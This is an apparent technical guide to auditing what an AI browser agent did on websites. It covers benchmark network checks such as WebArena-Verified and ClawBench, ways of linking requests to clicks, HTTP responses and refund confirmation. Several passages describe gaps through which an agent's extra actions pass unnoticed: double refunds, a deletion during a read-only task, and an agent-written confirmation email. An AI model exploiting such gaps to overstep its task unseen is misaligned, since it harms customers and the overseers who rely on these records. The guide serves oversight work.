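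| Click "Refund" | Yes, at once | The refund, but not the email to the customer |
| Type a note that the page keeps in local storage | No, unless a script sends it later | Nothing until then |
| Click "Export" for data already in the page | No | Nothing |
| Start a free trial | Yes, at once | The sign-up, but not the charge a month later |
| Schedule an email for Monday | Yes, at once | The scheduling, but not the delivery |
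| Edit a shared document | Yes, often over a WebSocket | Nothing in CELLMATE, which checks only HTTP requests |

The free trial and the scheduled email both begin with a request that CELLMATE could block. Blocking the sign-up also prevents the later charge, so a system that blocks requests in advance doesn't need a separate entry for the charge.

An investigator needs to know about the charge, but it will never appear in the browser's log. Developers could add later effects to the map's descriptions. The entry for the trial might read "starts a trial that costs 12 dollars a month after 30 days". The investigator would then know to check the following month's card statement.

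A map also can't show what caused a request. It would correctly label the shop's autosave as a saved draft, but it wouldn't show whether the agent triggered it.

### Checks that testers write in advance

Unlike investigators, testers know before the run which request should appear. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) relies on this knowledge. It is a corrected edition of WebArena, a benchmark that runs on the tester's own copies of a shop, a forum, GitLab and other sites. Release 1.2.3 has 812 tasks, including a harder subset of 258.

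According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, each run produces a HAR file and a file with the agent's answer in a fixed format. In the answer, the agent has to declare whether it retrieved data, changed something or only opened a page. A program scores both files without using an AI model or needing the websites to be running, so testers can rescore old runs after correcting a check.

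ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* lists what a check on the HAR file can match:

| Field | What it covers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `url` | The address, which can match exactly, by its beginning or by a pattern | Exact match |
| `http_method` | GET, POST and so on | GET |
| `response_status` | The server's status code | 200 |
| `headers` | Chosen headers, such as the page the request came from | None |
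| `query_params` | Values in the address | None |
| `post_data` | Values in the body | None |
| `event_type` | Navigation, modification or other | None |
| `last_event_only` | Whether to check only the last matching request | Yes |

Testers can also list values to ignore, such as a session number that differs in every run.

ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* describes a task in which the agent must open the page for product 123. The recording has three GET requests, for the home page, a search and the product page. The run passes the check, which requires the last request to have the product's address, a status of 200 and a header showing that the agent came from the search page.

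A similar check for the refund might be:

```json
{
  "evaluator": "NetworkEventEvaluator",
  "post_data_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "amount": { "type": "number" } }
  },
  "expected": {
    "url": "https://shop.example/api/orders/1042/refund",
    "http_method": "POST",
    "post_data": { "amount": "40", "currency": "USD" },
    "response_status": 202
  }
}
```

The program looks for requests with this address. It finds one in the log, at 14:03:07.260, and compares the method, status and posted data. All of them match, so the run passes. If the agent had refunded 400 dollars, the run would have failed.

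Without the lines for method and status, the program would default to a GET with a status of 200 and mark a correct refund as a failure. The check above also leaves out `event_type`, which ServiceNow's documentation ties to headers that browsers add when they load a page. A refund sent by a script wouldn't have those headers.

A check like this can pass a run that did too much. An agent that refunded order 1042 twice would pass, because the program either checks the last matching request or looks for any match, and doesn't count them. An agent that also refunded order 1043 would pass, since that request has a different address. WebPageBench's typed events have the same weakness.

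ServiceNow's *Evaluation* explains that tasks that change something or open a page typically have a network check, while tasks that only retrieve information may not. An agent asked for monthly sales could therefore delete an order along the way and still get full marks. Its HAR file would contain the deletion request, so a tester could add a general check for unexpected state-changing requests and rescore the old runs.

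ServiceNow lists the page's appearance, text and script state among the things that network checks can't verify. It doesn't list the database, but a HAR file doesn't show the database's contents either. *WebArena Verified*, the project's workshop paper, mentions verifying the server's state for tasks that change something. The public documentation describes the network check as the only evaluator for inspecting traces in the open-source build.

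The workshop paper also reports that the revised benchmark reduced false negatives (correct runs marked as failures) by about 11% for one agent. That figure combines the effects of the rewritten tasks, better text comparison and the network checks, so it doesn't show how much the network checks contributed.

### A final request that a person marks

Testers of a live website have no copy of its server and usually no documentation of its requests. The ClawBench researchers had a person complete each of the 153 tasks in a recorded browser and mark the request that would commit the final step. Each mark specifies a URL pattern, an HTTP method and any values the request body must contain.

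When an agent attempts the task, a program connected to Chrome through the DevTools Protocol compares each outgoing request with the marked one. Requests that don't match go through, so the agent works with the real site until it sends one that does. The program saves the matching request and blocks it before it reaches the website. According to the documentation for the current *ClawBench* package, the program then stops the agent and ends the recording.

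Each run produces five layers of evidence:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Session video | The whole session at 15 frames a second |
| Screenshots | One for each browser action, with its time |
| HTTP traffic | Every request, with its headers, body and values in the address |
| Agent messages | The model's text, reasoning and tool calls |
| Browser actions | Events in the page, such as clicks, keystrokes and scrolling |

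The package's description of the HTTP layer doesn't mention responses. Anyone copying the design for an investigation should record them too, since the refund number rf_88 was in a response.

In a test on the human runs, the blocking stopped the marked request every time and blocked no navigation traffic by mistake. This is good evidence that the blocking software works, but weaker evidence for the patterns, which came from people doing the same tasks. An agent that takes another route, such as clicking a different checkout button, might send a final request that the pattern doesn't cover.

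The 100% figure also has an exception in practice. For tasks that end in a payment, the current package uses a pattern that deliberately matches nothing, and the session runs until its time limit. The package's example is an order for Pad Thai on Uber Eats. The text describes the program catching the final POST, but then explains that no request can match the pattern for this task. The agent's lack of a valid credit card protects the user in this case.

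A pattern can also match too early. In one run, an agent was buying skincare products from a shop that uses Shopify's checkout. While it was still filling in the delivery address, the page sent Shopify a draft order with the street, city and phone number empty. The draft matched the pattern, although the agent never submitted the order. A person or a model therefore has to read the saved request before it counts as a purchase.

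In the original benchmark, an AI judge does this by comparing all five layers with the human run. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% for GPT-5.4.

Since May 2026, the package has used a newer set of 130 tasks by default, and its published results cover two stages. A program first checks whether the agent sent a matching request, and a model then judges whether the contents fulfil the user's instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 sent a matching request in 71 tasks. The judge accepted 58 of them when it gave unclear cases the benefit of the doubt, and 32 when it didn't. A model listed as Owl Alpha sent 19 matching requests, and the judge accepted none. A request's address and method identified the kind of action in these runs, but they were poor evidence that the agent had ordered the right thing.

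The researchers excluded tasks they couldn't make safe by blocking one request. These included real payments and subscriptions without a safe point to intervene, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and workflows with several irreversible steps in a row. They also excluded sites that require a government identity document or a code sent by phone.

If one of the remaining tasks needs an account, the agent normally registers one on the real website during the run, using an invented identity and a disposable email address, and the website keeps the account. The audit of 177,687 requests found no irreversible step in the task itself, but the new account is a lasting change outside the visible page.

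A safe benchmark can reasonably exclude workflows with several irreversible steps, but investigators have to account for them. An agent that books a trip may pay for the flight, then the hotel, then the insurance. An analyst who looks only for the last purchase in the log will leave the flight and hotel out of the account of what the agent did.

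## How can a request be tied to the click that caused it?

Sorting a log shows which requests changed something, but not which click caused each one. In the log for order 1042, six requests start within 1.5 seconds of the agent's click on "Refund". To tell what the agent did at step 7, the shop's staff need to know which of these requests the page would have sent without the click.

### A time window after the click

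The simplest method is to assume that the click caused any state-changing request that starts within, say, two seconds after it. It needs only timestamps from a common clock, so it works with a HAR file, a proxy log or a server log. In the refund example, it would attribute everything to the click, including the autosave.

The size of the error depends on how many unrelated requests the page sends. Suppose a page sends one unrelated write every 30 seconds on average, at random times. A 2-second window then contains 2/30 of an unrelated write on average. For events that arrive at random, the probability that the window contains none is e^(−2/30), so the probability that it contains at least one is:

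1 − e^(−2/30) ≈ 0.064

That is about 3 steps in 50. Over a 50-step session, the chance that at least one window contains an unrelated write is 1 − e^(−100/30), or about 96%.

At an error rate of 6.4% per step, false links make up much more than 6.4% of the links found, because most clicks change nothing. If 10 clicks out of 100 cause a write, the window finds those 10 writes, plus an unrelated write after about 6 of the other 90 clicks. About 6 of the 16 clicks that appear to have changed something therefore changed nothing.

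A half-second window would cut the chance of catching an unrelated write to 1.7% per step, but it would miss any change that the page delays for longer. The formula also assumes that the timing of unrelated writes is independent of the agent's actions. Many autosaves wait until typing has stopped for a set time, so they tend to go out just as the agent moves on to the next button. On such pages, the window catches more unrelated writes than the formula predicts.

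### The browser's user-gesture signals

Chrome adds a flag called `hasUserGesture` to its `requestWillBeSent` events. Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain* defines it as whether a user gesture initiated the request, but doesn't identify the gesture or give a time limit. Browsers generally check for a user gesture using a state called transient activation, which a click turns on for a few seconds. An unrelated autosave request sent during that time may also be flagged, so the flag can be little better than matching requests to clicks by timing alone.

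Browsers add the `Sec-Fetch-User` header, with the value `?1`, only to requests that load a page or frame because of a user's action. A proxy can log the header because it is sent with the request, and the page's scripts can't forge it. If the agent follows a link to `/orders/1042/cancel?confirm=yes`, the request will normally have this header. The refund POST won't have it, even though the click caused that request, because a script sends the POST without loading a page.

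Both signals also depend on how the agent's software clicks. Playwright's ordinary click uses the DevTools Protocol's input commands, and Chrome treats it like a mouse click. Some harnesses instead run a script that calls the button's `click()` method. The refund still goes out, but the browser marks the click as untrusted and doesn't count it as a gesture.

A request can also be wrongly tied to a click. The protocol's command for running a script in a page has an option, `userGesture`, that makes Chrome treat the script as the user's own action. If a harness turns this on for all its scripts, even a script that only reads the page's text could make a later request look like the result of a click. Testers can check their setup by trying each kind of click the harness uses on a page that sends one request from a button and another from a timer.

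### Following the call stack back to the click

The initiator is more informative because it can identify the code that sent the request. Its type may be "parser", for something the browser found while reading the page, or "script". For a script, Chrome can add the call stack, which lists the functions that were running at the time. The top line is the function that sent the request and the bottom line is where the code first started running, according to DebugBear's guide *Request Initiator Chains In Chrome DevTools*.

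For two of the shop's requests, the stacks might be:

```
POST /api/orders/1042/refund
  sendJson         api.js:88
  issueRefund      orders.js:214
  onRefundClick    orders.js:191

POST /api/drafts/17
  sendJson         api.js:88
  saveDraft        drafts.js:52
  --- timer ---
  startCountdown   drafts.js:12
  onNoteInput      drafts.js:31
```

The first stack ends in the function that the shop's developers attached to the "Refund" button. The second leads through a timer to the text box for notes, where the agent typed at step 5. The autosave is therefore a delayed effect of the typing, not of the click, although the two requests are only 640 milliseconds apart.

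The line marked "timer" requires the command `Debugger.setAsyncCallStackDepth`. When a timer fires, the browser starts a new call stack, and the functions that set the timer have already finished. The command makes Chrome store the earlier stack and join it to the new one. It also sets how many of these joins Chrome keeps. If the limit is 32 and a page checks for updates by setting a new timer each time, Chrome drops the start of the chain after 32 rounds.

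In *Thou Shalt Not Depend on Me*, Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues (2017) used initiator data to study why websites load outdated JavaScript libraries. They recorded a "causality tree" for each page, in which an arrow from A to B means that A caused B to load. They crawled the home pages of more than 133,000 sites and watched each page for 60 seconds. The median tree had 133 elements on popular sites and 38 on a random sample of .com sites.

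The crawl shows that a program can collect such records from very different pages. But the crawler scrolled and didn't click, so the trees cover only what pages load without a click. The study's accuracy checks tested whether libraries were identified correctly, not whether the arrows were right.

Even a complete call stack identifies only the function that handled the click, not the click itself. If the agent presses "Refund" on three orders, all three stacks may be identical, and the analyst has to use the order number or the time to tell the requests apart. On sites built with a framework such as React, the bottom of the stack is often the framework's own code, which is the same for every button. A plain HTML form or link may need no script. In that case there is no stack, and `Sec-Fetch-User` becomes more useful.

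### Missing initiators in Playwright and Firefox

In November 2021, a developer reported that a Playwright recording lacked the initiator for an image that a script had loaded, although ordinary Chrome gave a full call stack for the same page. In Lightrun's *[BUG] initiators missing from Chrome Debug Protocol messages*, a copy of the report, another developer explains that the Playwright session had not sent `Debugger.enable`, a command that Chrome's developer tools send when they open. After the developer sent that command and set the depth to 32, the initiator changed from "other" to a call stack.

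The report is marked as closed, but its remedy is this pair of commands, not a change to Playwright. Chrome DevTools' definition also still requires the Debugger domain for call stacks. A recorder should therefore send both commands before the agent's first page loads. It should also send `Debugger.setSkipAllPauses`, because a `debugger` statement could otherwise freeze the page in the middle of the agent's task. In a recording made without the first two commands, "other" may only mean that call stacks were off.

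In WebDriver BiDi, a request's initiator includes a type and an optional call stack. Firefox detects network events in one process and runs the page's scripts in another, so the call stack isn't available where Firefox creates the event, as the developer jdescottes explained in *Add "initiator" to "network.beforeRequestSent" event*. It was also unclear when the type should be "script", because the Fetch standard, which defines how browsers make requests, doesn't make the distinction that Chrome does.

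Firefox's developers split the work into two tasks in early 2024. The one for call stacks, jdescottes's *Add stacktrace to "network.Initiator" type for "network.BeforeRequestSent"*, was still open in late 2025. Anyone recording Firefox through BiDi can check a few requests for the initiator type, but it is safer not to rely on having the call stack.

### Carrying an action number through the page

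A tester who can add a script to the page can give each click its own number. The script stores the number when the click arrives, and a replacement for the browser's `fetch` function writes it down whenever the page sends a request. The difficulty is to keep the number through timers and other delays. For timers, the script could do this:

```js
let action = null;
const plainSetTimeout = window.setTimeout;

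window.setTimeout = (callback, delay, ...args) => {
  const cause = action;      // the action that set this timer
  return plainSetTimeout(() => {
    const previous = action;
    action = cause;          // restore it while the callback runs
    try { callback(...args); }
    finally { action = previous; }
  }, delay);
};
```

When the agent types the note, `action` is 5, and the timer keeps that number. When the timer fires, the autosave request is labeled 5, even though the agent has clicked "Refund" since then. Three clicks on the same button would get three different numbers, whereas a call stack can't distinguish them.

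The script has to treat every other kind of delay in the same way, but JavaScript's `await` keyword is hard to handle. It pauses a function until a result arrives, and the browser then resumes the function internally, without calling anything that a page's script can replace, so the number can be lost.

Performance-monitoring tools use the same idea. OpenTelemetry, an open-source set of tools for following a task through a software system, has a browser module that opens a record for a click and places the resulting requests under it. Real-user monitoring products, which measure how a site performs for its visitors, also group requests by click, but some do so by collecting every request until activity on the page stops. This is in effect a time window of variable length. An analyst who inherits such data should find out which method the product uses.

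*Understanding JavaScript Event-Based Interactions with Clematis* (Alimadadi, Sequeira and colleagues, 2016) describes a research tool that rewrites a page's scripts to record event handlers, timers and requests in a log. Clematis gives each timer an identifier that connects its start to its later effect. Its model of a session uses temporal links to show that one event happened after another, and causal links to show that an earlier event set up a later one. An investigator's log needs the same distinction, because a list sorted by time makes each event look like a consequence of the one before it.

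In one example, a form shows a message when the user clicks "Submit", but the message then fades away, to the developer's surprise. It fades because the click also triggers a handler on the box around the button. Browsers pass a click on to the elements that contain the one clicked. In the same way, a click on "Refund" may set off an analytics request that appears nowhere in the button's code.

In a test on one application, Clematis took about 15 seconds to prepare the code and then added about 219 milliseconds per page. It doesn't follow code that a page stores as text and runs with `eval`, and script errors can distort its model. Alimadadi and colleagues report that developers answered questions about a program much more accurately with Clematis, but those gains don't measure how often the causal links were right.

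### Browsers modified to record causes

Changing the browser avoids rewriting the page. *JSgraph* (Li, Vadrevu and colleagues, 2018) modifies Chromium where the part that displays pages meets the part that runs JavaScript. The modified browser logs each script, the handlers it registers, the event that triggers each handler, and the requests and page changes that follow. A tab runs only one piece of page script at a time, so anything that happens between the start and end of a handler must come from that handler.

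One test used a real attack in which a user searched for a film and ended up downloading malware. The system traced the download back through a fake update page, two redirects, a pop-up window and an injected script to a mouse press at position (606, 386) on the film site, on a page with 121 scripts. The log also linked the attack's last click to a timer that the click had set, which fired one second later.

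The recorded position would be valuable with an agent because an analyst could match it with the coordinates in Playwright's trace and link a request to one step, without relying on function names.

*Enabling Reconstruction of Attacks on Users via Efficient Browsing Snapshots* (Vadrevu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes ChromePic, a browser that records what a click landed on but doesn't trace what the click set off. ChromePic holds back each click until it has saved a screenshot and a copy of the page, so the page's scripts can't change the evidence first. In one test, a page swapped its "Play" button for a Facebook "Like" button for one second, and the snapshot showed the "Like" button under the click. An agent that works from screenshots can click the wrong button in the same way, because the page may change while the model is choosing where to click.

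| System | What it links | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| JSgraph | Clicks to requests and page loads, through handlers and timers | On 1,000 popular sites, a median of 3.2% more page-loading time and 6.8% more script time |
| ChromePic | Clicks to the state of the page | On Linux, 98% of snapshots took less than 120 milliseconds; on an Android tablet, less than 264 |
| Clematis | Clicks to handlers, timers and requests | About 219 milliseconds per page, on one application |

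This overhead is low enough to record every session. The evidence that the links are correct is weaker. Li and colleagues worked through a few attacks in detail, which shows that the method can recover a long chain but doesn't give an error rate for ordinary websites. Both modified browsers are based on very old versions of Chromium (48 and 50), so they are now more useful as designs than as tools to install.

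### Step labels in request headers

The harness can also label requests by calling `Network.setExtraHTTPHeaders` before each step to add a header such as `X-Agent-Step: run_31/7`. The label also reaches a proxy or the shop's server, and an error in the harness's clock can't affect it.

However, the command applies to all requests from the page. The autosave on order 1042 would also get the label for step 7, because the page sent it during that step. The label solves the problem of mismatched clocks, but it only identifies requests sent during a step, whether or not the click caused them.

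The W3C's Trace Context standard defines a common header for such labels, called `traceparent`. For step 7 it might be:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0d5a92b84f36a1d7c3e5f9082b64-0000000000000007-01
```

The four parts are the version, an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier for the operation that sent the request, and a field of flags. A server that supports the standard passes the trace identifier on to the systems it calls, so the shop's payment and email software might log it too, which would extend the trail beyond the browser. But a server can ignore an identifier from outside or replace it with its own.

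Whether the header is evidence of cause depends on what adds it. If the harness adds it to every request, it shows only timing. If the script that carries action numbers adds it only to requests with the number 7, it is as reliable as that script's tracking. The header looks the same in a server log either way, so whoever keeps the log has to record how it was added.

An extra header can also interfere with the page. Before sending an unusual header to another company's server, a browser may send a preflight, a short request for permission. If the server refuses, the real request fails, so adding the header could break a payment form that normally works. The preflight also adds a log entry, which an analyst shouldn't count as a separate effect. The initiator that Chrome records for a preflight can include the number of the request that triggered it.

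### Repeating the session without the click

A more direct test is to run the session again without the click. If the refund POST appears whenever the tester clicks and never otherwise, the click caused it. The autosave appears in both versions, so the click did not cause it.

Comparing a run that includes the click with one that omits it is fair only if both start from the same saved copy of the database. A script should repeat the recorded GUI actions, because a live agent might choose different ones the second time. The tester should also run each version several times and compare only the period up to the next step, since a missing refund changes which options the page shows afterwards. The runs without the click are essential because a timer that starts when the page loads can fire just after the click every time, and only those runs show that the click didn't cause the request.

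This is unsafe on a live shop, where each run would issue another refund. One alternative is to replay the server's recorded responses. *Recovering user-interactions of Rich Internet Applications through replaying of HTTP traces* (2018) describes D-ForenRIA, a tool for investigators who have only a log of requests and responses and want to know what the user clicked. A proxy answers the browser's requests from the log, so the real server receives nothing. The browser tries the possible clicks on each page, and the tool accepts a click if it produces the next requests in the log.

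Tying a request to a click is easier when the investigator already has a record of the clicks. The investigator only has to replay the session to just before step 7, click "Refund", and see whether the page sends the recorded POST. This method requires a complete, readable log of one user's session from its beginning, and a page that behaves the same way each time. More than one click can still match the request, because two buttons may send the same one.

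The closest thing to an accuracy figure comes from ClickMiner, an earlier system of this type (Neasbitt, 2015). It replayed recorded web traffic in a modified browser and recovered 82% to 90% of users' interactions, with false positives of 0.74% to 1.16%. Finding unknown clicks, as ClickMiner did, is harder than confirming a known one, but it was tested on the websites of the time, and today's pages rely more heavily on scripts.

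A newer option is to record the browser's whole execution. Replay's documentation describes a browser based on Chromium 108 that records library calls, such as those for network connections and timers. This lets a developer study the scripts afterward, but pages that use WebGL graphics or Web Audio may not replay correctly. A faithful replay always includes the click, so it helps with tracing but doesn't show what would have happened without the click.

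### Cases that break the chain

Some requests have more than one cause. If the agent types a note in three steps and the page saves it once, the save request contains text from all three. A record that links each request to only one step will leave out the other two.

Conversely, one click can cause several requests. If the refund POST fails, the page's script may send it again. The analyst should link both requests to step 7 and note that the second followed a failure. Clicking twice can produce the same two POSTs with the same two stacks. Agents are prone to this because a model that sees no change on the page may click again. The automation trace is then the most important record, since it shows whether the agent clicked once or twice.

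Requests that a page queues for later are harder to tie to a click. Suppose a click adds a refund to a list in the browser's storage, and a service worker sends everything on the list when the network connection returns. The worker's request has its own call stack, which doesn't lead back to the click because the two are linked through stored data.

A phishing attack that Li and colleagues reproduced has the same structure. One part of a script recorded each key the victim pressed, and another requested an image from the attacker's server every 200 milliseconds. In JSgraph's record, both parts lead back to the same script, but no arrow leads from a key press to an image request. Li and colleagues connected the two by reading the image addresses, which appeared to contain the key codes. An order number could similarly link a queued refund to the click that caused it. A unique value that the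 page creates at the moment of the click would be better, because an order can have two refunds.

A request can come before the click. *Leveraging Program Analysis to Reduce User-Perceived Latency in Mobile Applications* (Zhao, Laser and colleagues, 2018) describes an Android app in which one tap sends three requests for weather data. The paper's system sends such requests early, while the user is still deciding, so that the answers are ready in time. Some websites also load a link's target early, when the pointer moves over the link. If that link cancels an order by GET, moving the pointer over it could cancel the order, and an analyst who looks only at what follows each click will find no cause for the cancellation.

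### Grading each link

Since the methods differ so much in strength, a log that says only "caused by step 7" is hard to use later. Five grades would cover most cases:

| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tested | The request appears in repeated runs with the click and not in runs without it |
| Traced | An action number or unbroken call stack leads to the click, and no other click fits |
| Matched | The click and the request share a distinctive value, but part of the chain is missing |
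| Timed | The request followed the click, and nothing else connects them |
| Rejected | The evidence leads to a different cause |

With full call stacks, the six requests after the refund click might come out like this:

| Request | What the recorder found | Link to step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| POST `/api/orders/1042/refund` | The stack leads to the "Refund" button, which the agent clicked once | Traced |
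| POST to `metrics.example/collect` | The stack leads to a handler on the box around the button | Traced |
| POST `/api/drafts/17` | The stack leads through a timer to the typing at step 5 | Rejected |
| POST `/api/orders/search` | The code that handled the refund's response sent it | Traced |
| GET `/notices/77/dismiss` | The same code sent it | Traced |
| POST `/rpc`, binary body | A service worker sent it, with no stack leading to the page | Timed |

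The click therefore changed two things in the shop's data, because the page also removed a staff notice after the server accepted the refund. The request that removed the notice fell within the time window, but so did the autosave, and timing alone could not distinguish the two. The binary message stays labeled "timed" until the staff repeat the refund on a test order.

Each link should also include its evidence, so that someone else can check the grade:

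```json
{
  "request": "9124.57",
  "step": 7,
  "call": "call@41",
  "grade": "traced",
  "evidence": "async call stack to onRefundClick, orders.js:191",
  "delay_ms": 60,
  "other_candidates": []
}
```

Rejected links are worth keeping too. Without one, the next person to read the log may blame the click for the autosave again.

The grades rank kinds of evidence, but they aren't probabilities. A tester with a copy of the site can estimate how reliable "traced" is on that site by randomly picking 50 traced links between clicks and requests, then repeating each session without the linked click. If all 50 requests disappear, the true error rate on that site is probably below about 6%.

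## How can one tell whether the server carried out the request?

Tracing a request to a click shows only that the click led to an attempt. The shop may have refused the refund on order 1042, or accepted it and then failed to pay the customer. The first thing to check is the server's response, because most recorders save it with the request.

### What each response proves

The current HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), defines the status codes. For a POST that asks for a refund, they leave different questions open:

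| Response | Meaning under the standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The request succeeded, and the body gives the status or result of the action | Whether the body contains an error message |
| 201 with a new address | The server has created a record at that address | Whether the record is a completed refund or only a request for one |
| 202 | The server has accepted the request but not finished processing it | Whether the refund will go through |
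| 204 | The server has carried out the request and has nothing to add | What exactly changed, since there is no body |
| 303 with another address | The browser can fetch that address for an indirect answer | Whether the refund succeeded, until the browser has fetched the page |
| 500 | The server ran into an error | Whether the error came before or after the refund |
| None | Nothing | Everything |

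The shop's server answered the refund request with a 202, a code the HTTP standard calls "intentionally noncommittal" because the server may still reject the refund when it processes the request. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the log entry will show 202 whether or not the refund goes through. The response should describe the request's current status and point to an address where the browser can check progress. *202 Accepted*, a short guide to the code, mentions that the outcome can also be emailed to the user.

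A 204 response often accompanies changes that don't appear on screen. The HTTP standard describes it as common for "save" actions, where the user stays on the same page, and leaves it to the browser or the page's script to show that the save worked. If the developers didn't program that confirmation, the agent sees no change. After a DELETE request, a 204 confirms that the server has removed the record from its address. The standard doesn't require the server to destroy the data, so the service may still be able to restore something an agent deleted by mistake.

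Many sites redirect the browser after it submits a form, using status code 303 or the older 302. An analyst can learn more from the destination than from the code. A redirect to `/orders/1042?refund=rf_88` suggests success, while one to `/login` suggests that the session had expired and the shop ignored the form. With a 307, the browser repeats the POST at the new address, so the log contains two refund POSTs although the shop may have processed only one.

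Some sites report failures inside a 200 response. This is common with GraphQL. If the shop's page had reloaded the order list and requested the refund in one batch, the response might be:

```json
[
  { "data": { "orders": [ { "id": "1042", "total": 40 } ] } },
  {
    "data": { "refund": null },
    "errors": [ { "message": "Refund limit exceeded" } ]
  }
]
```

The list loaded and the refund failed, but the HAR entry records a single status, 200, for both. ServiceNow's network check has no field for the response body, so it could pass this run despite the failed refund.

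Codes in the 400s are usually good evidence that nothing changed. A 401, for example, means that the server did not apply the request because its login details were missing or invalid. A 500 is much weaker evidence of failure. The payment company Stripe's guide *Advanced error handling* advises developers to treat the outcome of a 500 as unknown, because the operation may have had side effects before the error occurred.

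### When no response arrives

If the refund POST times out, the request may never have reached the shop, or the shop's server may have crashed while processing it. The server may also have completed the refund and sent a response that got lost on the way back. The browser's log can look the same in all three cases.

If the agent clicks "Refund" again, the customer may get 80 dollars, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. The second click is risky because a refund by POST isn't idempotent, so doing it twice has a different effect from doing it once. Changing an order's status to "refunded" with a PUT is idempotent, because a second PUT leaves the status the same.

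Under the HTTP standard, clients should not repeat a POST automatically unless they can determine that repeating it is safe or that the server never applied the original. Some clients, according to the standard, resend a POST without confirming either condition if the connection closes before any part of the response arrives. A server may therefore receive two requests after a single click.

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard version of a remedy that many payment companies already use. The client creates a unique value, called an idempotency key, and sends it with the request:

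```
POST /api/orders/1042/refund
Idempotency-Key: "9b1f6c0e-52d7-4a86-b3c4-7e10d2a95f31"
```

The server stores the key with the result. If the page's script gets no response and sends the request again with the same key, the server recognises the repeat and returns the stored result without issuing another refund. The customer therefore gets 40 dollars, not 80, even if the first refund went through and only the response was lost. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes this case. Under the proposed standard, the server should answer with a 409 if it is still working on the original request, and with a 422 if the key arrives with different content, such as a refund of 400 dollars.

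The key is also a correlation identifier, a value that links two records of the same event. Two POSTs with the same key are two attempts at one refund. Stripe makes repeated attempts easier to identify by adding the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true` when it resends a stored response. If the shop logs the key too, its staff can use it to find out what happened to a request that the browser recorded as a failure.

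A key in the log doesn't guarantee any of this. Jena and colleagues warn against relying on a key unless the service documents that it supports it. Their proposal was still a working draft in its October 2026 version, and services differ in what they call the key and where they put it. PayPal uses a header named `PayPal-Request-Id`, while Square puts the key in the request body, so an analyst who searches only for `Idempotency-Key` will miss both.

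If the page's script creates the key when the refund form opens, the key protects against both lost responses and an agent that clicks twice. A script that makes a new key for every click protects only against lost responses, because the second click looks like a new refund.

Keys can also expire: Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that API v1, the older version of Stripe's interface, may delete a key after 24 hours, and that reusing the key after that can start a new operation. API v1 also stores 500 errors, so a retry with the same key returns the same error even if Stripe has since repaired the operation and moved the money. The shop's log could therefore contain only errors for a refund that the customer received. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises developers to check its records before retrying with either the old key or a new one.

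Stripe's keys cover requests from the shop's server to Stripe, which never pass through the agent's browser. To protect the whole path, a shop needs one key for requests from the page to its server and another for requests from its server to the payment company.

### Following refund rf_88

The shop's 202 leaves the refund unsettled. Several later records can help settle it, but most of them are outside the browser:

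| Evidence | Who has it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The number rf_88 in the response | Whoever recorded the browser's traffic | The shop has assigned a number to the refund |
| The refund's record, fetched again later | Anyone with access to the shop account | The shop now lists the refund as complete |
| A notification from the payment provider | The shop | The provider has booked the 40 dollars |
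| The confirmation email | The customer, and the shop's mail system | The shop has told the customer about the refund |
| A signed receipt | Whoever received it | An outsider can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it |

A transaction number is good evidence that the server received the request and acted on it, provided the number came from the server. Some pages make up their own numbers before sending a request. An analyst can rule this out here by checking that rf_88 appears in the response and not in the posted data. Even a number from the server does not show whether payment went through.

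Reading the record back settles more. Half a minute after the click, the harness or a member of staff could request `/api/refunds/rf_88` and receive:

```json
{
  "id": "rf_88",
  "order": "1042",
  "amount": 40,
  "currency": "USD",
  "state": "succeeded"
}
```

The request that reads the record back should bypass the browser's cache, which could return an old copy. Reading the record in a fresh browser profile is also safer than reading it on the agent's open page, where a script may be displaying text from local storage. Fetching the full list of refunds for order 1042 is better than fetching rf_88 alone, which wouldn't reveal a second refund, rf_89.

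A mismatch doesn't always mean that the original request failed, because another employee could have changed the record before anyone read it back. According to the standard, a successful response to a PUT request implies only that the change took effect when the server processed it.

The shop's record also shows only what is in the shop's database. For the money itself, the better source is the payment provider, which may notify the shop through a webhook, a request that one company's server sends to another's when something happens. An invented webhook for the refund might contain:

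```json
{
  "event": "refund.succeeded",
  "created": "2026-12-03T14:03:09Z",
  "refund": {
    "id": "pay_5501",
    "amount": 40,
    "metadata": { "shop_refund": "rf_88" }
  }
}
```

The provider has its own number for the refund, pay_5501, so without the last field the shop would have to match the two records by amount and time. Stripe recommends including a local identifier in the metadata for this reason. It also tells developers to expect webhooks about objects they never received a response for, which can happen when Stripe repairs failed operations after an outage. If the shop's server also passed on the agent's step label, the provider's record would include the link to step 7.

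Anyone who knows the shop's webhook address can send it a false notification, so Stripe signs its webhooks and tells developers to check the signature. Many services create such signatures with a secret they share with the recipient. A valid signature is enough for the shop to trust the message, but it wouldn't convince an outsider, because the shop could have produced the signature itself.

The browser doesn't send a separate request for the confirmation email, so the shop's staff would have to search the mail system's log for rf_88 or, if the email doesn't include that number, for the customer's address and the time.

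An email can be weaker evidence than a webhook, because some shops send "Your refund is on its way" as soon as they accept a request, before the payment provider has done anything. In the example, the shop sent the email three seconds after the provider booked the money, so it may have waited for the webhook, but the timing doesn't prove that. An email's main advantage is that it reaches someone who has no access to the browser or the server. Fowler's card alert had the same advantage, and it came from a company involved in the payment.

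A missing confirmation email is weak evidence that the request failed, since the email may be in a spam folder. An email in a mailbox the agent can use also needs checking, because the agent may have written it. Most large mail services add a signature from the sender's domain, which helps distinguish the shop's email from one the agent wrote.

A signed receipt is stronger evidence. The issuer signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the amount, that check fails. But the receipt proves only that the issuer made the statement, so a shop can sign a receipt for a refund that its bank later rejects.

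### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

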